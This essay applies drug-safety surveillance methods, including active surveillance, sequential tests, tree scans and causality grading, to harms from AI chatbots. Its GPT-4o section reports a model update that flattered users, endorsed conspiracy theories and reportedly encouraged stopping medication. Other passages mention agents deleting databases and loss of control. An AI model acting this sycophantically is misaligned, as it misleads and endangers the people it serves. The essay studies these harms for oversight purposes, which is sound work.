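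Dividing reported harms by a denominator does not correct for harms that nobody reports. Active surveillance avoids that problem by searching the records of a defined population for harms. The CDC set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink with four American health plans in 1990. By 2013 it covered over nine million members of ten plans (Davis, 2013, *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*). A study number links each member's files on vaccinations, diagnoses, procedures and membership. Researchers can use the membership file to distinguish a child who stayed healthy from one who left the plan.

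The detailed records stay with the health plans. A coordinating centre sends every plan the same program. For routine surveillance, each plan returns a few weekly counts by age and sex, such as how many children were vaccinated and how many then had a seizure. These counts showed that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about twice as many seizures as giving the chickenpox vaccine separately (relative risk 1.98, 95% interval 1.43 to 2.73). The CDC then advised separate injections for most young children's first dose. The counts can also help identify false alarms. When a few people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after a new meningitis vaccine in 2005, the Datalink's counts showed no increase, and vaccination continued.

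After rofecoxib was withdrawn, Congress told the FDA in 2007 to build a similar system for drugs. A pilot, Mini-Sentinel, started in 2009, and the full Sentinel system followed in 2016. Insurers and health systems convert their records into a common format, run the FDA's programs on them and return summaries.

Active surveillance let the FDA compare bleeding rates for the anticoagulant dabigatran and an older one, warfarin, which it could not do from reports alone. The FDA received many reports of serious bleeding with dabigatran after approving it in 2010. Doctors had little reason to report bleeding with warfarin, because they had prescribed it for decades and the risk was familiar. In 2012 the FDA used Mini-Sentinel to compare new users of the two drugs and found that bleeding was no more common with dabigatran. That comparison did not fully adjust for differences between the patients.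 A later FDA study of older Americans did, and found more bleeding in the gut with dabigatran but less in the brain.

Population records are much less useful for very rare harms. By mid-April 2021, members of the Datalink's health plans had received only about 113,000 doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and none had developed the clots. At the nationally reported rate of 0.87 cases per million doses, that many doses would produce about 0.1 cases on average. Detecting the problem required reports from the whole country.

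### Looking every week without extra false alarms

If analysts test a harmless product once at the usual 5% level, they have a 5% chance of a false alarm. If they test ten times as the data accumulate and stop at the first positive result, the chance is about 19%. The maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) keeps the total at 5%. The FDA often uses it, according to *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022), and researchers in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* ran it every month. The version for comparison with a known background rate works as follows:

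1. Choose the harm, the total chance of a false alarm and the point at which surveillance will end.
2. Calculate a critical value that a harmless product would have only a 5% chance of exceeding at any time before the end.
3. At each look, count the cases so far (c) and work out how many the background rate predicts (μ).
4. If c is greater than μ, calculate the log-likelihood ratio, LLR = c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ). This measures how much better the cases fit a raised risk than an unchanged one. If c is not greater than μ, the LLR is zero.
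5. Declare a signal if the LLR exceeds the critical value. Otherwise, continue.

Suppose a health plan expects one first psychotic episode every two weeks among members who use a certain chatbot. The plan will stop monitoring when the expected total reaches ten, which gives a critical value of about 3.5 for the LLR. After four weeks there have been four cases, compared with two expected, and the LLR is 0.8. After six weeks there have been seven, compared with three expected, and the LLR is 1.9. After eight weeks there have been 11, compared with four expected, and the LLR is 4.1, which is a signal because it exceeds the critical value.

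The Datalink's statisticians had to modify the original test, which compared no increase in risk with a single increase chosen beforehand. If a vaccine raised the risk by 20%, analysts testing for a 20% increase would find a problem, while those testing for a doubling would conclude that the vaccine was safe. Martin Kulldorff's "maximised" version instead uses whatever increase fits the data best.

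MaxSPRT protects only against chance. When Davis and his colleagues tested weekly surveillance on old data, a newer whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause more seizures than the one it replaced, although trials had suggested the reverse. The health plans had become better at recording seizures over those years. After the researchers adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* combines MaxSPRT with a correction for such distortions. The correction relies on "negative controls", outcomes the product cannot plausibly cause. If heavy chatbot users had twice as many cases of psychosis but also twice as many cases of appendicitis, analysts would have good reason to doubt that chatbots caused the extra psychosis.

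The test also assumes that old data stay the same. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, give an example with four adverse events. If the vaccine is harmless, each event has a one-in-three chance of falling in the four weeks after vaccination. All four fall in those weeks, which has a 1.2% probability if the vaccine is harmless, so the test signals a possible harm. The analysts later learn that one event happened outside those weeks. The probability of three or more falling within them by chance is 11%, more than twice the false-alarm probability the analysts had allowed for the whole surveillance.

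An AI provider would have this problem whenever it upgraded the classifier that labels its conversations, because the new classifier would label some old conversations differently. Silva and Maro solve it by deciding in advance how many wrong entries to allow for and setting stricter thresholds to match.

### Groups that report more than their share

Sequential tests can also run on individual reports when the goal is to find which groups of users a product harms most. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. The provider needs to know only each group's share of its users, which is easier to find out than a background rate.

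One version of the test works like a series of bets. Suppose teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's users, and the test checks whether they send more than 20% of the reports, twice their share. The analyst starts with a stake of 1. A report from a teenager multiplies it by, say, 1.32, and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.92. If the teenagers' true share of reports is 20%, these changes cancel out on average, so the stake is unlikely ever to grow large. If the analyst tests 20 groups and accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm, the stake has to reach 20/0.05, or 400. If teenagers send 40% of the reports, that would take about 100 reports. The real procedure adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

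Dai and colleagues ran the test on past reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. It would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The researchers already knew which condition to look for, so the result shows how quickly the test can find the group at risk once someone suspects a particular harm.

A group may also send more reports because its members are more likely to report a given harm. The test assumes a limit on this difference. If teenagers are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average user to report the same harm, and they send at least 1.75 times as many reports as their share of users would predict, their risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average. But the test cannot show that the product caused the higher risk, because it does not compare users with people who did not use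 the product. Young men, for example, have more heart inflammation than most people even without a vaccine.

### Searching a tree of outcomes

Sequential methods usually monitor harms that somebody already suspects, as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* points out. The tree-based scan statistic, often called TreeScan after its software, searches for harms that nobody has listed. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* describes its use on medical records:

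1. Arrange all diagnoses in a tree. A stoppage of the bowel is a leaf, for example, on the large branch "diseases of the digestive system".
2. Count the observed and expected cases among the drug's users for every leaf and every branch.
3. Calculate an LLR for each.
4. Simulate the same data thousands of times as if the drug had no effect, as in the likelihood ratio test for reports. Flag any leaf or branch whose real LLR exceeds the largest one in 95% of the simulations.

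This keeps the chance of any false flag in the whole tree at 5%. Grouping illnesses into branches helps when a drug causes several related illnesses, each too rare to stand out alone.

Another version also searches over time, looking for diagnoses that cluster at some interval after vaccination. Analysts therefore don't have to guess when a harm will appear, as *Active surveillance for adverse events of influenza vaccine safety* notes. This version compares each person only with themselves at other times. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, a review of 44 studies, found 10 that applied the method to drugs and 16 that applied it to vaccines.

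### What usage logs add

An AI provider can arrange conversations in a tree, as drug surveillance does with diagnoses. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to sort conversations with its model Claude without employees having to read them. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that are close together when the topics are similar, then groups them into clusters. A language model names each cluster and arranges thousands of them under a few dozen broad headings. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

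To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right broad heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. This result is good evidence that Clio can measure what people commonly use Claude for, but weaker evidence that it can measure unusual harms, because it finds patterns only across many conversations.

Clio revealed problems that Anthropic's other safeguards had missed. It uncovered a coordinated abuse scheme in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. It also showed that the safety filters were wrongly flagging statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters and often missing translations of sexually explicit text. These findings concern misuse and faulty filters, not injuries that Claude caused to users.

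In January 2026, Anthropic researchers published an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations that looked for signs that the model was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for such distortion in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. This is a rate of potential rather than confirmed distortion, because the researchers could see what Claude had written but usually not what the user did next.

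### A tree of conversations

Clio's hierarchy is structured like a tree of diagnoses, so a provider could run a tree-based scan over it, though nobody appears to have published such a scan.

Suppose a provider randomly assigns half of its users to a new version of its model, and a classifier marks replies that could harm someone. If the new version is no worse than the old one, about half of the marked replies in each cluster should come from it. For a cluster with n marked replies, c of them from the new version, the log-likelihood ratio is LLR = c ln(2c/n) + (n − c) ln(2(n − c)/n).

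| Invented example | Marked replies from new version | Marked replies from both versions | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping antidepressants | 14 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Changing insulin doses | 15 | 21 | 2.0 |
| Mixing medicines with supplements | 13 | 19 | 1.3 |
| Whole branch: medication advice | 42 | 60 | 4.9 |

The branch stands out even though none of the three topics does. A split at least this uneven in the new version's direction would occur by chance in about one in 750 branches. That would be striking in a tree with 20 clusters but unremarkable in one with thousands, so the provider would need the simulations.

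The tree must also stay fixed. Clio forms new clusters from each batch of conversations, so this month's "medication advice" may not cover the same kinds of conversations as last month's. The provider could build the tree from older conversations and then sort new ones into it, with a separate branch for those that fit no existing cluster. New kinds of use would collect in that branch, so it would deserve close attention. The provider should also count each user once per cluster, because otherwise one person with many conversations could create a signal.

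Such a scan would show on which topics harmful replies had become more common, even if nobody had named those topics beforehand. It would miss any kind of harm the classifier had not learned to recognise.

### Why a prevalence is not an effect

The most widely quoted figures from usage logs come from OpenAI. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

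OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. Suppose that 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis, and that a classifier finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly. The measured prevalence will be 0.16%, more than twice the true 0.07%, and most of the people flagged will show no signs of psychosis.

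Even a perfect count would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed. More than 1% of American adults make a suicide plan in a given year, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will receive many messages about suicide even if it affects nobody. Suppose 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis. If the rate among comparable people who don't use the product is 500 in a million, there is an excess of 200 per million to explain, but if it is 900, users are doing better than expected. OpenAI's estimate is consistent with either case because it is based on ChatGPT conversations and so can't include a rate for people who don't use ChatGPT.

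The same applies to posts on public forums. Dai and colleagues traced the growth of Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support. They note that without data on overall usage, the posts cannot establish how common such use is or what caused the growth.

A provider can learn more from changes over time than from a single figure. If signs of psychosis increase from 0.07% to 0.10% in the week after an update, and neither the users nor the classifier has changed, the update is a plausible cause. A provider could run MaxSPRT on such counts, with the earlier rate as the background.

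Most logs still don't include the outcome, and a provider has no equivalent of the Datalink's membership file to show why a user stopped writing. Logs from AI agents are a partial exception because they often record the harmful act, such as deleting a database or sending a payment to the wrong account, although they may not record the cost to the business.

### Privacy and links to outside records

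To protect users' privacy, Clio's models leave private details out of both the conversation summaries and the cluster descriptions. Clio then discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the clusters that analysts could see.

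Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy, a standard method, does give one by adding enough random noise to a result that no single person's data can change it much, but it is hard to apply to written descriptions. Other researchers have since studied how to extract private information from such a system's output (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) and developed a stress test for leaks in summaries of clusters (*CanaryBench*, 2026). Providers should therefore have outsiders try to extract private information from such summaries before they are published.

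Privacy protection also hides rare harms. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size, and a system with that limit would have discarded the six cases that halted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum size, allows results to be traced to individual accounts and restricts access to a few employees. A provider that looks for injuries to users needs a similar arrangement, with clear rules on what those employees may do when they find someone in danger.

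Researchers need outside records to learn what happened to people after their conversations. The Datalink offers a model. Users could agree to let an independent body match their accounts to their health records. The provider would supply a few facts about each person, such as weekly hours of use and model version, and the health plan would supply diagnoses. Only counts would leave the secure system.

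Such a panel would have to be large. About 27 people in 100,000 develop a first psychotic disorder each year. Among 100,000 volunteers, a product that doubled the risk would raise the expected cases per year from 27 to 54, which analysts would almost certainly notice. A product that raised the risk by 10% would add about three cases, less than the normal year-to-year variation. The volunteers might also differ from other users, since people who are becoming paranoid are unlikely to give a technology company access to their medical records. Asking for consent when people open an account would reduce this problem.

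Comparing heavy with light users is also difficult because heavy use can be an early symptom of an illness as well as a cause. Someone who is becoming manic, for example, may sleep little and talk to a chatbot all night. Dates in the linked records would help to distinguish symptom from cause by showing whether a person's use increased before or after the first signs of illness.

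## Judging cause and deciding what to do

To judge whether a drug harmed one patient, assessors check whether the harm came after the drug, what else could explain it, and what happened when the patient stopped taking it. Assessors can ask the same questions about a chatbot user. They can also rerun the conversation, which has no equivalent in medicine.

### Grading a single case

Suppose a man in his thirties starts talking to a chatbot, model A, for several hours every night. In the same week he starts taking steroid tablets for his asthma, and steroids occasionally cause psychosis. Three weeks later he believes that his employer is spying on him through his phone, and a psychiatrist confirms that he is deluded. The belief has grown stronger as he has spent more hours talking to the chatbot. His sister takes the phone away, he keeps taking the tablets, and the belief fades within ten days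 without other treatment. Two months later, after finishing the tablets, he goes back to the chatbot, and the belief returns within a week.

*Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2008 review that counted 34 methods for judging such a case. One of the most common is the WHO-UMC system, in which an assessor weighs the whole case and chooses one of six categories. The man's case could fall into any of the six, depending on what the assessor knows.

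| What the assessor knows (invented case) | WHO-UMC category |
|---|---|
| The sister writes that he "went mad" after using the chatbot, and staff have asked her for details | Conditional |
| She never replies, and nobody else can supply the details | Unassessable |
| The belief began three weeks after he started using the chatbot and taking the steroid | Possible |
| It faded when he stopped using the chatbot but kept taking the steroid | Probable |
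| It returned when he used the chatbot again without the steroid | Certain |
| Instead, the transcript shows that he already held the belief in his first conversation | Unlikely |

*Adverse Reaction Reporting*, from New Zealand's medicines regulator Medsafe, sets four conditions for rating the link between a drug and an adverse event as "certain". The timing must be plausible, and no other illness or substance can explain the event. The patient must have recovered after stopping the drug and, if restarting it was appropriate, fallen ill again. The event must also be a recognisable effect of the drug or a clearly identifiable clinical event.

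The other common method, the Naranjo scale, replaces overall judgement with ten scored questions. Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto published it in 1981. LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver damage from drugs, lists the points for each answer, and "don't know" always scores zero.

| Question | Yes | No | After he stopped | After he resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do conclusive earlier reports exist? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
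| 2. Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve on stopping? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 4. Did it return on resuming? | +2 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Did it return on a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
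| 9. Had the patient reacted this way before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | | 4 | 9 |

On the Naranjo scale, a score of 1 to 4 means "possible", 5 to 8 "probable", and 9 or more "definite". The man's case therefore moves from "possible" to "definite" if doctors have looked for other causes and found none. Before he resumed the drug, the same facts rated "probable" under the WHO-UMC system, because an assessor could discount the steroid, whereas the Naranjo scale deducted a point for it.

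Suppose the man was also sleeping only three hours a night, which can contribute to psychosis. In *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, Hammad, Afsar and colleagues (2023) warn against treating a step in the causal chain as a rival cause. For example, if a drug raises blood pressure and a patient taking it has a heart attack, the high blood pressure does not rule out the drug as a cause. If the man stayed awake because he was talking to the chatbot, his lack of sleep may be part of how the chatbot harmed him. If he was already sleepless and used the chatbot to pass the time, his lack of sleep is a rival cause.

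Hammad and colleagues regard a positive rechallenge, in which the reaction returns when the patient restarts the drug, as one of the strongest kinds of evidence. They give less weight to recovery after the drug is stopped, because some illnesses come and go, and no clear weight if the patient also received treatment. But rechallenges are rare. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6,228 of 1,484,350 American drug cases from 2024, or 0.4%, recorded a positive one.

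A chatbot rechallenge is also harder to interpret. The man chose to go back to the chatbot, possibly because he was already becoming ill again. His messages from the first evening back might show whether the relapse began before he returned, but nobody should ask him to use the chatbot a third time to find out.

### How often assessors agree

Mouton and colleagues had four experienced assessors grade 48 drug-event pairs, with two assessors grading each pair under the WHO-UMC system. The two grades matched for 34 pairs, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.61. With the Liverpool tool, a newer flowchart of explicit questions, the grades matched for only 22 pairs, and kappa fell to 0.27. Under both methods, one assessor leaned towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely".

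Agreement between reviewers using the Naranjo scale has varied across studies. Its developers reported kappas of 0.64 to 0.71 on 63 cases, but LiverTox cites a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which two reviewers agreed on 45%, with a kappa of 0.17. Using fewer categories does not solve the problem. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes an FDA study in which three assessors sorted reports into those that were at least "possible" and the rest, and all three agreed on 61% of them.

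Training helps assessors agree. Ha and colleagues' three experts failed to reach a modest target for agreement in their first pilot. They discussed their differences, passed a second pilot and then reached a kappa of 0.76 on 337 pairs. An AI provider could train its assessors in the same way, have two of them grade each serious case independently, and publish how often they agree.

Language models could do some of the grading. The best combination of model and prompt in Ha and colleagues' tests matched the experts on 80% of pairs, though it did poorly on those the experts had graded "possible". *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) reports 79% agreement on the final Naranjo category. But a junior assessor turned the AI's notes into scores, and a junior assessor had also drafted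 the expert scores, so the figure may overstate how well the system performs. The system also treats every psychiatric disorder as subjective, so the man in the example would lose his point for objective evidence and his case would drop from "definite" to "probable".

### Weighing many cases together

A grade for one case does not establish that a product causes a harm in general. For groups of cases, Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* page names the nine considerations that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965.

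| Consideration | Question for chatbots and delusions |
|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common are delusions among users than among comparable people? |
| Consistency | Do different clinics, countries and methods give the same result? |
| Specificity | Do users develop a distinctive kind of delusion, or every kind of distress? |
| Temporality | Did heavy use begin before the first symptoms? |
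| Gradient | Does the risk rise with hours of use? |
| Plausibility | Is there a likely mechanism, such as a model's tendency to agree? |
| Coherence | Does the link fit what psychiatrists know about how delusions develop? |
| Experiment | Do cases become rarer after a rollback, or differ between randomly assigned versions? |
| Analogy | Does something similar, such as a friend who shares the delusion, have the same effect? |

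Temporality is the only indispensable criterion for judging cause, since a cause has to come before its effect. Assessors should not simply count how many of the criteria are met. Hammad and colleagues note that a weak association or the lack of a known mechanism does not rule out a causal link. They also advise assessors to establish what happened before asking what caused it. People who report "chatbot psychosis" may be describing mania, grief or a new religious belief, and grouping these together could hide a real link between chatbot use and one of them.

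Ball and colleagues found that how experts reason from case reports to a conclusion about cause is poorly defined beyond general principles. An outsider can't check a company's assessment from the grade alone, so the assessment should also record which evidence persuaded the assessors and what would have changed their minds.

### Repeating the conversation

Experiment is often the hardest of the nine kinds of evidence to obtain for drugs on the market, but it can be among the easiest for AI. Balendran and colleagues proposed reproducing a failure and then removing components one at a time, which engineers call ablation. Suppose the provider finds the message in which the man first asked whether his employer was spying on him, restores the conversation up to that point, and generates the next reply 200 times under each of four conditions.

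| Invented test | Replies that agree he is being spied on |
|---|---|
| Everything as it was that night | 60 of 200 |
| Memory of earlier conversations removed | 22 of 200 |
| The app's system prompt removed | 58 of 200 |
| Previous version of the model | 6 of 200 |

The new version and the memory feature seem to matter, while the system prompt does not. Repetition is necessary because a model's answers vary at random. A single replay would have produced a harmless answer 70% of the time, which might have led investigators to rule out the model as the cause. Ten replays would all produce harmless answers only about 3% of the time. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 replays to reliably find a failure that occurs once in a thousand answers.

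Removing one component at a time can still miss a cause. If the memory feature and the system prompt were each enough to produce the failure, removing only one would not stop the failure. Investigators should also remove components in pairs, at least when single removals have no effect.

Replays are hardest to arrange when part of the original situation is missing. The model may have read a web page that has since changed, or the app's developer may not have kept the system prompt. Later parts of the conversation are also hard to replay, because the man's next message answered a reply that the model may not give again. Investigators can regenerate one reply at a time with the original history, or have another model play the man, which means guessing how he would have responded. None of this is possible if the provider has deleted the version he used. Providers should keep every released version,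 with its settings, for years after retiring it.

The replay also tests only the chatbot's reply. The new version agreed with the false belief about ten times as often, but the man still had to trust the answer. If an AI agent deletes a company's database, its output causes the harm almost directly, so reproducing the deletion nearly proves the cause. When someone becomes deluded or sells their house on a chatbot's advice, the harm also depends on a human decision, so investigators still need the case histories and comparisons that drug assessors use.

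### Comparing versions at random

Randomised comparison can also cover the human part. A provider releasing an update can randomly assign users to the old or new version and count the outcomes in each group. Suppose a serious outcome affects 5 users in 10,000 on the old version and 6 in 10,000 on the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the provider needs about 860,000 users in each group. Few drug trials could be that large, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the two groups together would include about one user in 300.

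It would be wrong for a provider to give people a version it already suspects of serious harm just to measure the damage. The provider can avoid most of that problem by keeping a small random group on the old version while everyone else moves to the new one, since everyone who gets the update would have received it anyway. The comparison still needs a rule for stopping early and an outcome worth measuring, which usually means using follow-up surveys or linked records in addition to the logs.

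Rolling back to an earlier version is like a dechallenge for all users at once. If harmful replies then become rarer, the withdrawn version was probably responsible, unless something else changed on the same day. A drop in complaints is weaker evidence, because people may stop complaining once they hear the company has dealt with the problem.

### How European regulators handle a signal

Investigators cannot study every signal this thoroughly, so someone has to decide which ones deserve the effort. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out the European procedure:

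1. *Detection.* Staff at the agency, national regulators or the company notice a possible new link, or a change in a known one.
2. *Validation.* They check whether the link is already known, how strong the cases are and whether it matters medically. If the evidence is too thin, they record a "non-validated signal" and stop for the time being.
3. *Confirmation.* A national expert or regulator responsible for the drug has 30 days to decide whether the signal needs discussion at European level.
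4. *Prioritisation.* The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) decides whether the signal needs a full assessment, and how quickly.
5. *Assessment.* An appointed member leads a review of all the evidence, including data the committee requests from the company.
6. *Recommendation.* The committee recommends what to do, which may be nothing.

Regulators prioritize safety signals mainly by how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people use the drug, and whether those people include vulnerable groups. They also consider what would happen to patients who lost the treatment, and whether similar drugs might have the same effect. By these criteria, three reports of a chatbot recommending ten times the safe dose of a drug should take priority over 300 complaints about flattery. If some of the flattered users had stopped taking their medication, those cases should become a separate,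 urgent signal.

The company must monitor its products, validate the signals it finds and send regulators anything that might affect the drug's licence. It can even conclude that one of its own signals is false. But regulators search the same European database themselves, and the company has no vote on the committee. It must notify the authorities of the most urgent problems within three working days of recognising them. It must also keep dated records of its decisions and the reasons for them, so an inspector can find out who knew what and when.

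An AI provider could copy all these steps internally, including the records, but its own managers would still make the final decision.

### How long withdrawals have taken

The European procedure does not guarantee speed. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs withdrawn between 1950 and the end of 2014, identified from regulators' records and the medical literature. The median time from the first published report of the harm to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and a quarter of the drugs took 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years.

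Some of that improvement may not be real. A drug launched in 2005 could enter the study only if it was withdrawn by the end of 2014, so the recent cases leave out any later withdrawals. Onakpoya and colleagues found that the first reports came sooner after launch for newer drugs. But the time from report to withdrawal did not shorten consistently among drugs launched after 1960, and earlier reports were not followed by faster withdrawals.

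Later evidence is more encouraging but limited. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* cites a median of about one year between the first report and withdrawal. The figure comes from a different set of drugs, so it doesn't show that delays have fallen from three years to one.

Regulators often acted on weak evidence. For 71% of the 462 withdrawn drugs, the best evidence was case reports, with no study comparing users and non-users. The share was 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s and 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the recent group contained only 26 drugs. Countries also disagreed, with 179 of the drugs withdrawn in only one country and 43 withdrawn worldwide.

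People can die while a drug regulator waits for better evidence, but acting early can take a useful drug from people who need it. Withdrawing an AI update usually does less harm because users get the previous version back, so a provider can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a drug regulator would need.

### Responses short of withdrawal

Withdrawal is the least common response. About a third of the Spanish alerts led to restrictions on use, and regulators changed the official product information for almost half of the medicines. In similar studies, only 5% to 7% of the drugs under alert left the market.

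| Response for a drug | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Add a side effect or warning to the leaflet, or write to doctors | Publish a known limitation, warn users in the product, or notify the businesses that use the model |
| Lower the dose or limit the length of treatment | Limit session length, memory or the number of actions an agent may take |
| Exclude patients at high risk | Switch off a feature for teenagers, or refuse certain uses |
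| Allow use only under supervision | Require human approval before an agent sends money or deletes data |
| Suspend sales during an investigation | Halt a rollout or disable one tool |
| Withdraw the drug | Roll back the version or retire the model |

AI providers can also repair the product while people are using it. They can rewrite a system prompt or add a filter within hours, whereas a drug company cannot change a tablet that a patient has already taken home. For medical devices, a correction like this can legally count as a recall. A repaired model is partly a new product, though, and may fail in new ways. The provider should repeat the replays that exposed the problem, run its ordinary tests, and watch the new version as closely as any other release.

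Warnings are the easiest response and probably the weakest for a chatbot. When a drug gets a new warning, a doctor can read it and prescribe something else. Chatbot users have no such intermediary, and someone who is becoming deluded is unlikely to realise that a warning about delusions applies to them.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI made these decisions about its sycophantic update of April 2025 without a formal signal procedure. The fullest account is its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it published days after withdrawing the update.

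The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a new reward signal, a score that training teaches the model to maximise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a small randomised comparison, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded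 well.

The comparison measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and people often like being agreed with. A larger one would have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. The testers' vague doubts were better evidence because they alone did not depend on users' approval or on questions written in advance.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. Complaints spread on Twitter over the following days. Dai and colleagues describe posts in which ChatGPT endorsed conspiracy theories or the belief that the earth is flat. Other users provoked absurd answers to show how far the model would go. Examples of the sycophancy spread easily online because it affected almost everyone and made funny screenshots. Dai and colleagues point out that a less entertaining failure that harmed only a small group might not have attracted any attention.

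By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday 28 April began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. By the company's dates, the update was live for about five days, slightly less than Dai and colleagues' account suggests. Making the two changes so close together was sensible for users, but it meant that OpenAI could not tell from a fall in complaints which change had worked. Similarly, when a doctor stops one drug and starts another, it is hard to know why the patient recovered.

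OpenAI then promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user ratings looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. It had already said in its first statement that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

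### What a formal signal procedure would have changed

Applying the European criteria probably would not have stopped the release. When the testers said "feels slightly off", an assessor would have had no cases, no defined harm and positive results from a randomised comparison, and could reasonably have declined to validate the signal. But the assessor would have had to record the testers' doubt, ask what they meant and give a reason for setting the doubt aside. That might have led someone to score the transcripts for flattery, which would have taken a day or two.

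The European guideline's deadlines would not have made OpenAI's rollback faster. If OpenAI recognised an urgent problem on Sunday 27 April, a rule of three working days would have required it to notify a regulator by Wednesday, a day after the rollback was complete. The 30 days allowed for confirming an ordinary signal would have been far too long. However, the guideline lets regulators and companies take protective measures before an assessment is finished, and an AI procedure would have to do this routinely.

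The main difference would have come after the rollback. OpenAI investigated why its tests had missed the problem, but a safety committee would also have asked what had happened to users. Some people had posted that the model encouraged them to stop taking their medication, and someone could have contacted them to find out whether they had stopped and whether they had become ill. The committee would probably have asked whether the restored version had a milder form of the same fault, and whether competing chatbots had it too, since regulators routinely check whether a whole class of drugs shares an effect.

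Those questions mattered because the restored version was still GPT-4o, and relatives were already describing delusions that had developed over weeks. A committee with an open signal about a chatbot reinforcing false beliefs would have had a reason to collect these accounts in May instead of leaving them to journalists. It might not have established the cause sooner, but it could have recommended a warning or a limit on very long conversations while it investigated.

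Deciding what to do and judging cause call for different people. A provider's own staff need the authority to roll back a version within hours, without waiting for proof. People who don't depend on the product's success should review the case over the following weeks, with access to the transcripts and the power to keep the signal open after the company considers the problem solved.

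## Harms that surveillance after release finds too late or not at all

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o was a fairly easy failure to catch and reverse, because users noticed it within days and OpenAI still had the previous version. The main objections to the drug analogy concern harms that nobody would notice in time or that nobody could undo.

### When the first event may be a catastrophe

Surveillance after release detects a harm only after it has hurt people. American officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six women had developed blood clots. Regulators can work this way because a drug harms people one at a time, and new cases mostly stop when doctors stop prescribing it. But an epidemic started with a model's help would continue after the provider withdrew the model, and an AI system that nobody could switch off would also keep acting. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*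 (2026), which deals with emergency planning, adopts a definition of loss of control in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

A long period without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of safety. Ten such years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 26%, because 0.74^10 is roughly 0.05. This calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but providers replace their models every few months.

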